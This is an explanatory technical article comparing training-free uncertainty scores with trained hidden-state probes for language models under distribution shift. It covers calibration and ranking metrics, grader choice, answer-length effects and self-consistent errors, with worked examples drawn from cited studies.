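# Trained and Training-Free Uncertainty Estimators for Language Models Under Distribution Shift

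## What uncertainty estimators predict and how they are scored

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. An uncertainty estimator is any procedure that gives an answer a score meant to track whether it is correct. With a usable score, a system can return the answers that are probably right and pass the others to a person. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) gives healthcare as a field where this matters, because mistakes there can do serious harm. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) opens with a medical example in which someone reports high cortisol and low ACTH on a hormone test and asks what to do. A reply with no confidence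 attached gives that person little to act on, and a wrong reply with high confidence is dangerous.

Take a simpler question. Someone asks which planet has the shortest day, and the model answers "Jupiter". How likely is that to be right?

One approach reads the score off the model's own probabilities. At every step the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Suppose it wrote "Jupiter" as two tokens, with probability 0.80 for the first and 0.95 for the second given the first. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.76. In general, for a question x and an answer y made of L tokens,

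$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x),$$

where $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens already written. The literature calls this score maximum sequence probability, or MSP. It needs nobody to mark any answers, which makes it a training-free score (many papers say "unsupervised").

The other approach trains an estimator on the model's past answers. For example, a developer has the model answer a thousand questions and grades each answer, which gives it a correctness label. As the model writes an answer, each of its layers computes a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A small classifier, called a probe, learns to predict the labels from these hidden states, while the model itself stays unchanged. Given the hidden states behind "Jupiter", the probe estimates the probability that the answer is correct. A probe is one kind of trained estimator ("supervised"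 in many papers). Kapoor and colleagues also study another kind, in which the language model itself is trained further on the graded answers.

A trained estimator's source domain is the data it was trained on, and its target domain is the data it is used on. A probe trained on pub trivia and then used on questions from hospital patients may have learned a pattern that holds only for trivia.

A few methods don't fit neatly into either group. Most trained estimators learn from correctness labels, but *Where Is Uncertainty Observed* (2026) lists probes that learn to reproduce semantic entropy (how widely several sampled answers spread over different meanings) or the confidence the model states in words. The benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues includes density methods, which measure how far a new input lies from a set of training examples. Neither kind strictly requires a grader, but both depend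 on data from a source domain, so a change of domain can hurt them too.

### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. To see the difference, suppose an estimator gives five answers confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the answers turn out to be right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

Ranking depends only on the order of the confidences. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.4, the correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs. The exception is 0.6 against 0.7, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every confidence doesn't change the order, so AUROC stays the same.

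The halved numbers mean something quite different to a reader, though. Three of the five answers are right, and the average confidence has gone from 0.68 to 0.34. The property that has suffered is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated model as one whose predictions at confidence p are correct with probability p, for every p: out of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be right. With finite data nobody can check every value of p, so the standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the n predictions into M bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

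$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose there are two bins, split at 0.5. With the original confidences, the upper bin holds four answers with average confidence 0.75, three of them right, so its gap is zero. The lower bin holds one wrong answer at 0.4, so ECE is 0.08. After halving the confidences, all five answers fall into the lower bin, with average confidence 0.34 and accuracy 0.6, so ECE is 0.26.

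The measure is more sensitive to the choice of bins than is ideal. With ten bins, the same five answers give 0.36 before halving and 0.34 after, because nearly every answer is alone in its bin and the measure mostly reflects noise. Real evaluations have far more answers, but the number of bins still varies. Guo and colleagues used 15, while Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 10 in *From Signals to Transfer*.

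Good calibration does not imply good ranking either. If three of the five answers are correct, an estimator that gives all five a confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of zero, because its confidence matches the accuracy. Its AUROC is 0.5, because it does not rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

Calibration is often easy to repair, at least on familiar data. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's logit z, the raw number it turns into a probability, by a constant T, the temperature. For an estimator with one output, the confidence becomes σ(z/T), where the function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A T above 1 pulls all confidences towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. The developer picks the T that best fits some held-out labelled data. Since T is positive, scaling changes neither the order of the answers nor the AUROC. Temperature scaling worked very well in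 the image and text classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested. For a 110-layer network on a 100-class image task, it cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Temperature scaling cannot bring the halved confidences above up to the true accuracy of 0.6, because they all lie below 0.5 and no temperature can move a score across 0.5. Platt scaling, the older method it is based on, computes σ(az + b) and can do this because the offset b moves every score in the same direction. A more serious limit is that temperature scaling assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. If the target questions are harder than the source questions, a temperature fitted on the source leaves the confidences too high, even where the ranking is as good as before. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier large comparison in which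 accuracy and calibration both got worse under shift.

Someone who wants to send the least certain tenth of answers to a human reviewer needs only the ranking, while someone who shows the confidence score to users also needs calibration, since people seem to act on it. In a preliminary study by Kapoor and colleagues, 181 participants took a multiple-choice exam with a language model's help. They relied on the model more when a calibrated confidence was high, and largely ignored randomly drawn confidences. The weakest participants benefited most, and average accuracy changed little.

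### Selective prediction and the prediction-rejection ratio

Selective prediction means answering only when the confidence clears some threshold. In the running example a threshold of 0.75 lets two answers through, both right; a threshold of 0.5 lets four through, three of them right. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) sums up this trade-off over all thresholds. Reject the least certain answer, then the next, and at each step record the average quality of the answers that remain. The area under that curve is AUC. PRR compares it with two others, the area for rejecting at random and the area for an oracle that always rejects the worst remaining answer:

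$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{unc}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{rnd}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{rnd}}}.$$

The numerator of the PRR is the estimator's gain over chance, and the denominator is the largest gain possible on those answers. As the set of five answers shrinks to one, the average quality of the remaining answers is 0.6, 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1 for the estimator and 0.6, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1 for the oracle. Random rejection stays at 0.6 on average. The estimator's mean is 0.803 and the oracle's is 0.87, so the PRR is 0.203/0.27, or about 0.75. A score of 1 matches the oracle, 0 is chance, and a negative score means the estimator rejects good answers faster than random rejection would. A PRR of 0.5 is respectable, unlike an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

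AUROC needs every answer to be either right or wrong, so when the grade is a number between 0 and 1, the researcher must choose a cut-off. Vashurin and colleagues complain that this choice has been quite arbitrary, so results from different papers are not comparable. They prefer PRR because it uses the graded score directly. Neither metric measures calibration.

### How an answer gets its grade

All of these measures take the correctness label as given. This is harmless for multiple choice, but for free text a person or a program must judge whether an answer means the same as the reference.

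The oldest automatic methods compare strings. Exact match requires identical text, substring match checks whether the reference appears inside the answer, and ROUGE-L scores how many words the two share in the same order. All take little compute but make predictable errors. Kapoor and colleagues point out that substring matching rejects "NYC" when the reference is "New York City", and accepts a rambling answer that contains the right string among several wrong ones. Vashurin and colleagues note that adding "not" barely changes a word-overlap score, although it reverses the meaning.

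AlignScore replaces string comparison with a smaller language model trained to judge whether one text supports another, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Vashurin and colleagues use the model's answer as the evidence and the reference as the claim, so that an answer with the right entity and some extra explanation still gets credit. The third option is to have a strong language model judge the answer, given the question and the reference.

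Kapoor and colleagues compared automatic graders with human graders on five subjects of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, after removing the answer choices. Substring matching misstated the model's accuracy by 16.8 percentage points on average, GPT-3.5 Turbo by 8.7 and GPT-4 by 4.5. GPT-4 was not better on every subject, and it was off by 14.5 points on philosophy. These figures slightly understate every grader's errors because they compare overall accuracy, where a wrongly accepted answer and a wrongly rejected one cancel out.

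In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) had one of their own researchers pick the better answer from pairs of answers. They then measured how well each grader reproduced those picks, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none.

| Grader | SciQ (science questions) | TriviaQA (trivia) | XSum (news summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
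| ROUGE-L | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| AlignScore | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

With 50 pairs per dataset and one human, the differences between the last three rows are too small to trust. The drop on summaries is large enough to believe, and it affects all reported results on long answers, where a poor result may be due to the estimator or the grader.

The choice of grader changes an estimator's score, even on short answers. Stacey and colleagues tested one hidden-state probe on familiar data and got a PRR of 0.63 with AlignScore as the grader, 0.68 with the GPT-5 judge and 0.70 with ROUGE-L. Srey and colleagues, who use language-model judges, say that their results measure agreement with the chosen grading method. The grader that supplies the training labels also affects how well a probe transfers.

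### What can change between source and target

Researchers call any difference between the two domains a distribution shift. The subject can change, as in the work of Kapoor and colleagues, whose training mix contained almost no social science, which MMLU tests heavily. The question format can change, as when an estimator trained on multiple choice is tested on open questions. The task can also change, for example from answering questions to summarising articles, and the length of the answer can change with it. In the data of Stacey and colleagues, answers average 2.1 words in the short-form datasets and 37.5 in the long-form ones. The source of the labels can change too. Srey and colleagues trained probes on grades from one Google model and tested them on long biographies and similar texts graded by an OpenAI model, so part of any drop in performance there could come from differences in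 how the two models grade.

These changes rarely come one at a time. Stacey and colleagues built a ladder of five settings, called ProbeDrift, and kept the training set at 1,800 examples throughout. When the test set is SciQ, the ladder looks like this:

| Setting | Training data |
|---|---|
| In distribution | SciQ |
| Leave-one-out | 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, question answering and summarisation mixed |
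| One dataset, same task | MedQUAD (medical questions) |
| Several datasets, different task | Three summarisation datasets, 600 examples each |
| One dataset, different task | SamSum (summaries of chat conversations) |

Leave-one-out counts as a near shift, because the training mix contains datasets similar to the test set, and the different-task settings count as far shifts. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that the steps combine changes in length, domain and difficulty that they cannot separate. Terms also vary between papers. A "cross-task" test in Srey and colleagues goes between short factual questions, yes-or-no verification and multiple choice, all of which Stacey and colleagues would count as question answering. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier work on probes and found no two papers that used the same combination of shifted datasets.

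What one can do about a shift depends less on these labels than on whether only the mix of inputs changes or the relation between hidden states and correctness changes too. Suppose a probe has learned that answers with a certain pattern in the hidden state are right 90% of the time. If the target domain has fewer such answers but they are still right 90% of the time, what the probe learned about the pattern still holds, and the probe is mainly weak on hidden states it seldom saw in training. If answers with the same pattern are now right only half the time, more source data of the same kind cannot fix the probe, because the rule it learned is false in the target domain. Stacey and colleagues find signs of this second case. Simple probes still work when they are trained and tested on the same dataset, so the hidden states contain information about correctness in each dataset, but probes trained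 on one dataset do not transfer well to another.

Training-free scores have no fitted rule that distribution shift can make outdated, but shift can still affect them. As Kapoor and colleagues stress, the probability of a sequence falls as the answer gets longer, whether or not the extra words are true. A probability of 0.3 can therefore mean doubt about a one-word answer and near-certainty about a full sentence.

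On data similar to their training data, trained estimators usually outperform training-free ones, but by widely varying margins. Stacey and colleagues found that a probe on the middle-layer hidden states of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B reached a PRR of 0.63 on short answers, against 0.57 for MSP. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the same kind of probe scored 0.58, below MSP's 0.64, though a more elaborate probe reached 0.66. On long answers, the probe scored 0.32 with both models, while MSP did no better than chance. Srey and colleagues report that the lead of probes on raw hidden states narrows considerably when the test data differ from the training data. Since MSP needs no labels, whether a probe justifies the labelling depends on how much of its lead remains.

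## Confidence scores that need no labelled data

A training-free score uses only what the language model computes while it answers or when it is prompted again. The two scores that need the least computation come from the token probabilities of a single answer. Semantic entropy compares several answers to the same question. P(True) and stated confidence come from asking the model about its own answer.

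### Scores from one answer

Maximum sequence probability (MSP), the product of the token probabilities, was 0.76 for "Jupiter". Researchers usually compute it on the greedy answer, which the model writes by taking the most probable token at every step. This doesn't always produce the most probable whole answer, so the "maximum" is approximate.

Perplexity corrects for MSP's fall with length by averaging the log-probabilities over the L tokens:

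$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)\Bigr).$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean more uncertainty. "Jupiter" gets about 1.15. Because perplexity averages over tokens, many high-probability tokens can hide one uncertain token. Suppose a 40-token sentence contains a surname with a probability of 0.1, while every other token has 0.99. The sentence's perplexity is 1.07, which indicates more confidence than for "Jupiter", although the surname is close to a guess.

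Both scores also mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about the facts. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice test in which a synonym of one choice is added. A sensible model splits that choice's probability equally between the two wordings, so each looks less likely than the original choice did alone. An open question has a great many ways to word the same answer, and the model's probability is spread over all of them.

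### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy gets around the wording problem by comparing meanings. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, describe the computation, which comes down to four steps:

1. The model answers the same question about ten times, with random sampling switched on so that the answers can differ.
2. An entailment model, a smaller model trained to judge whether one text implies another, compares the answers in pairs. Two answers that imply each other go into the same group, so "Jupiter" and "It's Jupiter" end up together.
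3. Each group gets a probability, the sum of the sequence probabilities of the distinct answers in it.
4. The score is the entropy over the C groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{C} p(c_i \mid x)\,\log p(c_i \mid x).$$

Suppose seven of the ten answers mean Jupiter, two mean Saturn and one means Neptune. If we simplify by using each group's share of the samples as its probability, the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and log 10, or 2.30, if all ten meant different things. An entropy over exact wordings would also be 2.30 if no two answers were worded the same, even though seven of them agree.

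The score is calculated for the question rather than the reply, so it stays at 0.80 whether the model finally replies "Jupiter" or "Neptune". Kapoor and colleagues avoided this problem by using the probability of the group closest to the reply as the confidence. Every version depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how much the sampled answers vary and is separate from temperature scaling. At a temperature of zero, the ten answers are identical and the entropy is 0 for every question.

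### Asking the model about its answer

For P(True), a developer shows the model the question together with its own answer and asks whether the answer is true. The score comes from the probabilities of the next token:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{“True”})}{P(\text{“True”}) + P(\text{“False”})}.$$

Stated confidence is a number, such as "90%", that the model writes and a program extracts. This works even with commercial services that return only text. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which these numbers were often overconfident. P(True) seems to need a capable model. Vashurin and colleagues cite a 2022 result in which it beat MSP across a variety of tasks for models with at least 70 billion parameters.

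The costs differ a good deal:

| Score | Extra work for one answer | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | Yes |
| Perplexity | None | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | About ten more answers, plus 18 to 90 short calls to an entailment model | Yes, unless shares of the samples replace them |
| P(True) | One more call, which produces one token | Yes |
| Stated confidence | None if the model gives it with the answer, one more call if someone asks afterwards | No |

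The range for the entailment model assumes Cao and colleagues' grouping procedure, which compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. Ten answers then need 9 pairs if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, with two calls per pair. The entailment model is small, so most of the computation goes into generating the samples. Some researchers avoid generating several answers by training probes to predict semantic entropy from a single one. The method in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) also needs only one answer, and at each step it adds up the probabilities of next tokens that have similar meanings.

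Cao and colleagues combine sampling with self-assessment by turning the groups of sampled answers into the options of a multiple-choice question and adding "None of the above". The confidence score is the probability the model gives to the option containing its original answer. With Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA, this method reached an AUROC of 0.94. The AUROC was 0.87 when the sampled answers were used as options without grouping, and 0.89 when the model was given only its own answer, which is essentially P(True). They report competitive results with two extra samples, while some other sampling methods needed sixteen.

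### Longer answers

These scores have no fitted rule, but developers usually add a step before using them, and that step can become outdated. Vashurin and colleagues note that raw scores confuse users, and every method they consider for converting scores to a confidence between 0 and 1 needs a held-out calibration set. One method sorts the calibration answers into bins by score and reports each bin's average quality as the confidence. Like confidences from a fitted temperature, these averages are too high when questions are harder than those in the calibration set.

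A threshold is the simplest such addition, but differences in answer length alone can make it fail. Suppose the model gives every token a probability of 0.9. A 3-token answer then has an MSP of 0.9³, or 0.73, and a 40-token answer has 0.9⁴⁰, or 0.015. If a developer set the threshold at 0.5 after testing on short answers, the system would reject every answer longer than six tokens. To pass, a 40-token answer would need an average probability of about 0.98 per token. A threshold chosen on long answers can also be too low for short ones. With a threshold of 0.01, a 3-token answer passes even if each token had a probability of only 0.22.

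Perplexity is 1.11 for both the short and the long answer in this example, so it removes this problem. Resetting the threshold also helps. If the developer only wants to send the least certain tenth of the answers to a reviewer, they can find the new threshold from the scores of unlabelled answers in the target domain. Neither step helps when long and short answers are mixed and the ranking partly sorts them by length.

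Semantic entropy also has difficulty with long answers. Two sampled biographies of the same person rarely imply each other, because each contains details the other lacks. Nearly every sample then forms its own group, so the entropy is near its maximum whether or not the biographies are accurate.

Answer length also distorts the experiments that compare these scores. Santilli and colleagues tested eight estimators with four models on four question-answering datasets. They repeated the comparison with seven graders, keeping everything else the same. They also included answer length as an estimator. It did about as well as real estimators when the grader compared words or sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), but came last when a language model did the grading. ROUGE-L in its usual form and MSP both favour short answers, so a short answer tends to get both a good grade and high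 confidence, which makes MSP look better than it is.

Their derivation shows why random grading errors do less harm. Suppose 90% of the answers that a grader marks right are right, 90% of those it marks wrong are wrong, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the confidence score. An estimator with a true AUROC A then gets a measured AUROC of

$$0.5 + (A - 0.5)(0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.1 \times 0.1).$$

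When grading mistakes are unrelated to the confidence score, every estimator's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, for example from 0.80 to 0.74, so the ranking doesn't change. When the mistakes depend on something that also affects the score, such as answer length, some estimators gain and others lose, which can change the ranking. Santilli and colleagues suspect that this inflated the ranking of MSP in an earlier benchmark. They also had four people label each of 450 answers, and found that language-model judges and AlignScore agreed best with the human labels. Their experiments cover only question answering, though earlier work found the same length bias in graders of summaries.

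Length is sometimes a real sign of error, however. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents in which people marked the unsupported passages. For Llama-2-13B, the share of answers with an unsupported passage rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Token count alone reached an AUROC of 0.75, above every uncertainty estimator tested on that model, but among answers of similar length it was close to chance, at 0.54 to 0.57. Within the five length groups, MSP had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 for Mistral 7B but was at or below chance for the two Llama-2 models. Correcting for length can therefore remove useful information in one domain and a bias in another.

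### Stronger models and unfamiliar questions

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether better language models also have better training-free scores. They used Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral 7B models on MMLU, both in its original form and with the answer choices removed. On multiple choice, the probability of the chosen option ranked answers well, and ranked them better in more accurate models. On open-ended questions, perplexity was a poor guide to correctness and was no better in more accurate models.

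Prompting models for their confidence did little better. Across the same range, more accurate models were no better calibrated, and their AUROC was only slightly higher. Even the strongest model, when prompted, ranked its answers less well than the weakest model that Kapoor and colleagues had fine-tuned to judge its own answers. Their sampling method was well calibrated but ranked answers very weakly, while stated confidence ranked them fairly well but was poorly calibrated, even after temperature scaling.

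Some of these results change with newer models. Cao and colleagues scored seven Qwen and Gemma models on TriviaQA with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. As Qwen2.5 grew from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, P(True) improved from 0.171 to 0.140 to 0.117, while sequence probability got worse, from 0.167 to 0.200 to 0.227. Scale thus seems to improve P(True) but not sequence probability, at least within the Qwen2.5 family. Google's Gemma-3-12B had a P(True) score of 0.215 on TriviaQA, worse than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. On Natural Questions, another set of short factual questions, sequence probability scored worse than a constant 0.5 for six of the seven models.

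Changing the dataset affects these scores too. When each model saw only its own answer, AUROC was 0.09 to 0.14 lower on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA for every model, although nothing had been trained on either dataset.

A harder kind of novelty is a question about things the language model has never met. Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, tested twelve estimators on Llama-2-7B-chat. They used two reading-comprehension datasets as familiar territory, CoQA and bAbIQA, and a third dataset, ALCUNA, made of questions about invented entities. "Out of distribution" here means new to the language model, whereas for a trained estimator it means new to the estimator. The PRR values with human grades were as follows:

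| Score | CoQA | bAbIQA | ALCUNA (invented entities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Perplexity | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | −0.03 | −0.38 | 0.33 |

The human grades don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that P(True) and density methods do best on unfamiliar questions. P(True) did much better on ALCUNA than on the other two sets, but only one of the twelve estimators scored lower there. Mean token entropy, a training-free score that averages the model's uncertainty about each next token, came first with 0.71. The result for density methods came mainly from grades given by other language models, and Agnimo and colleagues found two density methods among the worst five in 10 of their 12 combinations of model and dataset.

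The choice of grader had a larger effect than the choice of estimator. On ALCUNA, MSP had a PRR of 0.78 with an embedding-based grader, 0.51 with human graders and −0.37 with Google's Gemma as the judge. Wang and colleagues also gave "I don't know" the top grade on that dataset, so a confident refusal counted in a score's favour. The experiment shows that these scores can keep working on new facts, but it covers only one old model and one unfamiliar dataset, which is too little to show which score to prefer.

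Agnimo and colleagues give broader evidence on that choice. They ranked 46 estimators on four tasks with three older models, and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. The average agreement was between 0.09 and 0.13 when they changed the dataset but kept the model, and between 0.30 and 0.71 when they changed the model but kept the dataset. A developer who finds the best training-free score on one task therefore learns very little about which will be best on the next. Agnimo and colleagues still recommend MSP as a strong, low-compute baseline where token probabilities are available.

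This is partly because tasks define errors differently. In RAGTruth, a true statement counts as an error if the supplied document does not support it. The model may have good reason to be confident in that statement, in which case a score based on its confidence will not flag it.

### Errors that the model repeats

In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) show how agreement among samples can mislead. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" every time. The semantic entropy is zero, which is the most confident score possible, but the correct answer is Canberra.

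In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much these errors hurt the estimators. They drew 15 samples per question and called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as that answer. They tested how well each estimator separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and, in a separate comparison, from inconsistent errors. The ranges below cover four models, each on SciQ and TriviaQA.

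| Score | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

The result in the bottom row follows partly from the test's design. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the samples agreed, so semantic entropy had almost no chance of flagging them. The fall in the other two rows is more informative because the selection did not use either score directly. In their tests on Qwen2.5 and Llama models of different sizes, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. If that pattern continues, sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. It would also miss a larger share in a target domain full of popular misconceptions. Tan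 and colleagues name misconceptions in the training data as a possible cause of self-consistent errors, but did not test this.

Chen and colleagues conclude from such cases that the mainstream training-free methods are forms of unsupervised clustering, which measure how consistent a model is with itself and cannot measure whether it is right. This nearly describes the algorithm for semantic entropy. They extend the claim to P(True) because answers with high and low P(True) form separate clusters in the model's hidden states. They leave out perplexity and token-level entropy, which do no clustering and which they consider weak on free text.

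Chen and colleagues also reply to several objections. One is that an uncertainty score should reflect what the model believes, so a firmly held false belief should get high confidence. They accept that belief and correctness differ, but say the distinction is little use to someone relying on the score, and that researchers already grade these scores against correctness when they report AUROC. Another objection is that consistency is a good enough proxy, given the high AUROCs in published tests. They reply that easy cases dominate those averages, and they would rather measure how many errors can be detected with a score while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1% of correct answers.

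The second reply is persuasive for high-stakes uses, and the results of Tan and colleagues support it. The argument about P(True) is weaker. Because P(True) is computed from the hidden states, those states should separate high scores from low ones whether or not the scores track truth. P(True) also kept some ability to detect self-consistent errors, up to 0.75, where sampled answers gave no warning. Chen and colleagues themselves report that semantic entropy and P(True) rarely flag the same questions, whereas two measures of the same consistency should agree more often. On one science dataset, the 10% of questions that each score rated most uncertain had an overlap of 0.08, measured as shared questions divided by all questions flagged by either, compared with about 0.05 for two random selections.

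In Tan and colleagues' tests, hidden-state probes trained on correctness labels suffered less from self-consistent errors. The probes had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.69 to 0.79 when trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

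## Probes trained to predict correctness from a model's internal states

Tan and colleagues trained their probes on graded answers, and the probes did not depend on agreement between samples. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build such a probe and compares it with several training-free scores. The experiments used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in a base version and an "instruct" version further trained to follow instructions.

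### Building a probe

The developer first collects answers from the language model itself. Orgad and colleagues took up to 10,000 training questions from each of ten datasets and let the model phrase its answers freely. The wording of the prompt matters because it changes the hidden states. Srey and colleagues compared prompts that asked for only the answer, for one sentence of reasoning first, or for step-by-step reasoning. On two multiple-choice datasets, probes were generally weakest with the one-sentence prompt, although the language models answered no less accurately. But with Gemma-3-12B on maths problems, reasoning improved both the answers and the probes. They recommend asking for only the answer by default.

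The developer then grades the answers. For most datasets, Orgad and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the reference answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. Grading errors carry over into the probe because the grades are its only training labels. Srey and colleagues had a person check 100 answers from each of three datasets. On SciQ, the person agreed with ROUGE-L on 55% of answers, with AlignScore on 60%, and with a language-model judge on 94%. Probes trained on the judge's labels also had the highest AUROC.

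For each graded answer, the developer stores a hidden state. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model produces a hidden state for every token at each of its 32 layers, so the developer has to choose a layer and a token. Each hidden state is a vector h of 4,096 numbers. To choose the layer, Orgad and colleagues held back a fifth of the training data, trained a probe for each layer on the rest, and kept the layer whose probe worked best on the held-back data. The best layers were usually in the middle or later part of the network.

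The probe turns the stored vector into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

It has one weight in w for each number in h, plus the offset b. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise the cross-entropy over the n graded answers,

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[z_i \log p_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr],$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the probe gives an answer a probability of 0.9. If the answer is right, it adds 0.11 to the sum, and if it is wrong, it adds 2.30. Each answer shifts w by an amount proportional to (z − p)h. The wrong answer therefore pushes w away from its hidden state nine times as hard as the right answer pulls w towards its own.

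A probe with 4,097 parameters can fit a few hundred training answers perfectly, even if the labels are random. Orgad and colleagues limit this overfitting by penalizing large weights. Srey and colleagues, who had about 1,000 answers per dataset and trained on 80% of them, stop training once performance on validation data no longer improves.

The language model already computes the hidden state h while writing an answer, so scoring the answer takes no further pass through the model, only a dot product. The probe does require access to the hidden states, which rules out commercial services that return only text.

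### Choosing the token

Suppose a model is asked which planet has the shortest day and answers, "The planet with the shortest day is Jupiter, which turns once in about ten hours." Most earlier probes read the model's internal state at the last token of the answer or the last token of the question. Orgad and colleagues instead read it at the exact answer tokens, which they define as the tokens that would change whether the answer is correct if they were altered. In this example, those are the tokens of "Jupiter".

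Probes trained at many positions show a consistent pattern. The signal is strong right after the question, weakens as the model writes, peaks at the exact answer, and rises again near the end, though to a lower level. The table gives AUROC on test questions from the same dataset as the training questions. Winobias tests whether a model can tell which of two professions a pronoun refers to, including cases that go against gender stereotypes. Math consists of arithmetic word problems.

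| Model and dataset | Probe at last token | Probe at exact answer | Best training-free score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Math | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Winobias | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Math | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

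The last column shows the highest of 14 training-free scores on each row, which favors the training-free methods. These scores include averages, minimums and maximums of the token probabilities, and P(True). With Llama, the probe's lead is only 0.04 on TriviaQA and 0.06 on Math, compared with 0.10 and 0.17 with Mistral.

Much of the probes' lead over training-free scores comes from the choice of token. A probe at the last token does worse than the best training-free score on TriviaQA and Math with Mistral, and on Math with Llama. Training-free scores also improve when computed over only the exact answer tokens. With Mistral on TriviaQA, the lowest token logit (the score before conversion to a probability) had an AUROC of 0.63 over the whole answer and 0.75 over the exact answer alone.

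Results for the base models were more mixed. On TriviaQA, the exact-answer probe scored 0.84 with Mistral, against 0.85 for the lowest token probability, and both scored 0.82 with Llama. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a training-free score beat every probe for base Mistral, by 0.93 to 0.88. On Winobias and Math, the probes led by at least 0.12 with both base models. Orgad and colleagues did not test semantic entropy or any other score that compares sampled answers, so their results don't show whether the probes would beat those scores.

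They locate the exact answer with simple rules when a dataset has a fixed set of possible answers. For open questions, they search the text for the reference answer and, if it isn't there, ask Mistral-7B-Instruct to extract the answer. This search needs the reference, which nobody has for a new question. It also locates right answers differently from wrong ones, and a probe could conceivably pick up on that difference. This is less of a worry for Winobias, where the answer is one of two professions, and reading the exact answer helped there too. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA answers, each language model could extract the exact answer from its own text 95% to 99% of the time, so a deployed system could work without the reference.

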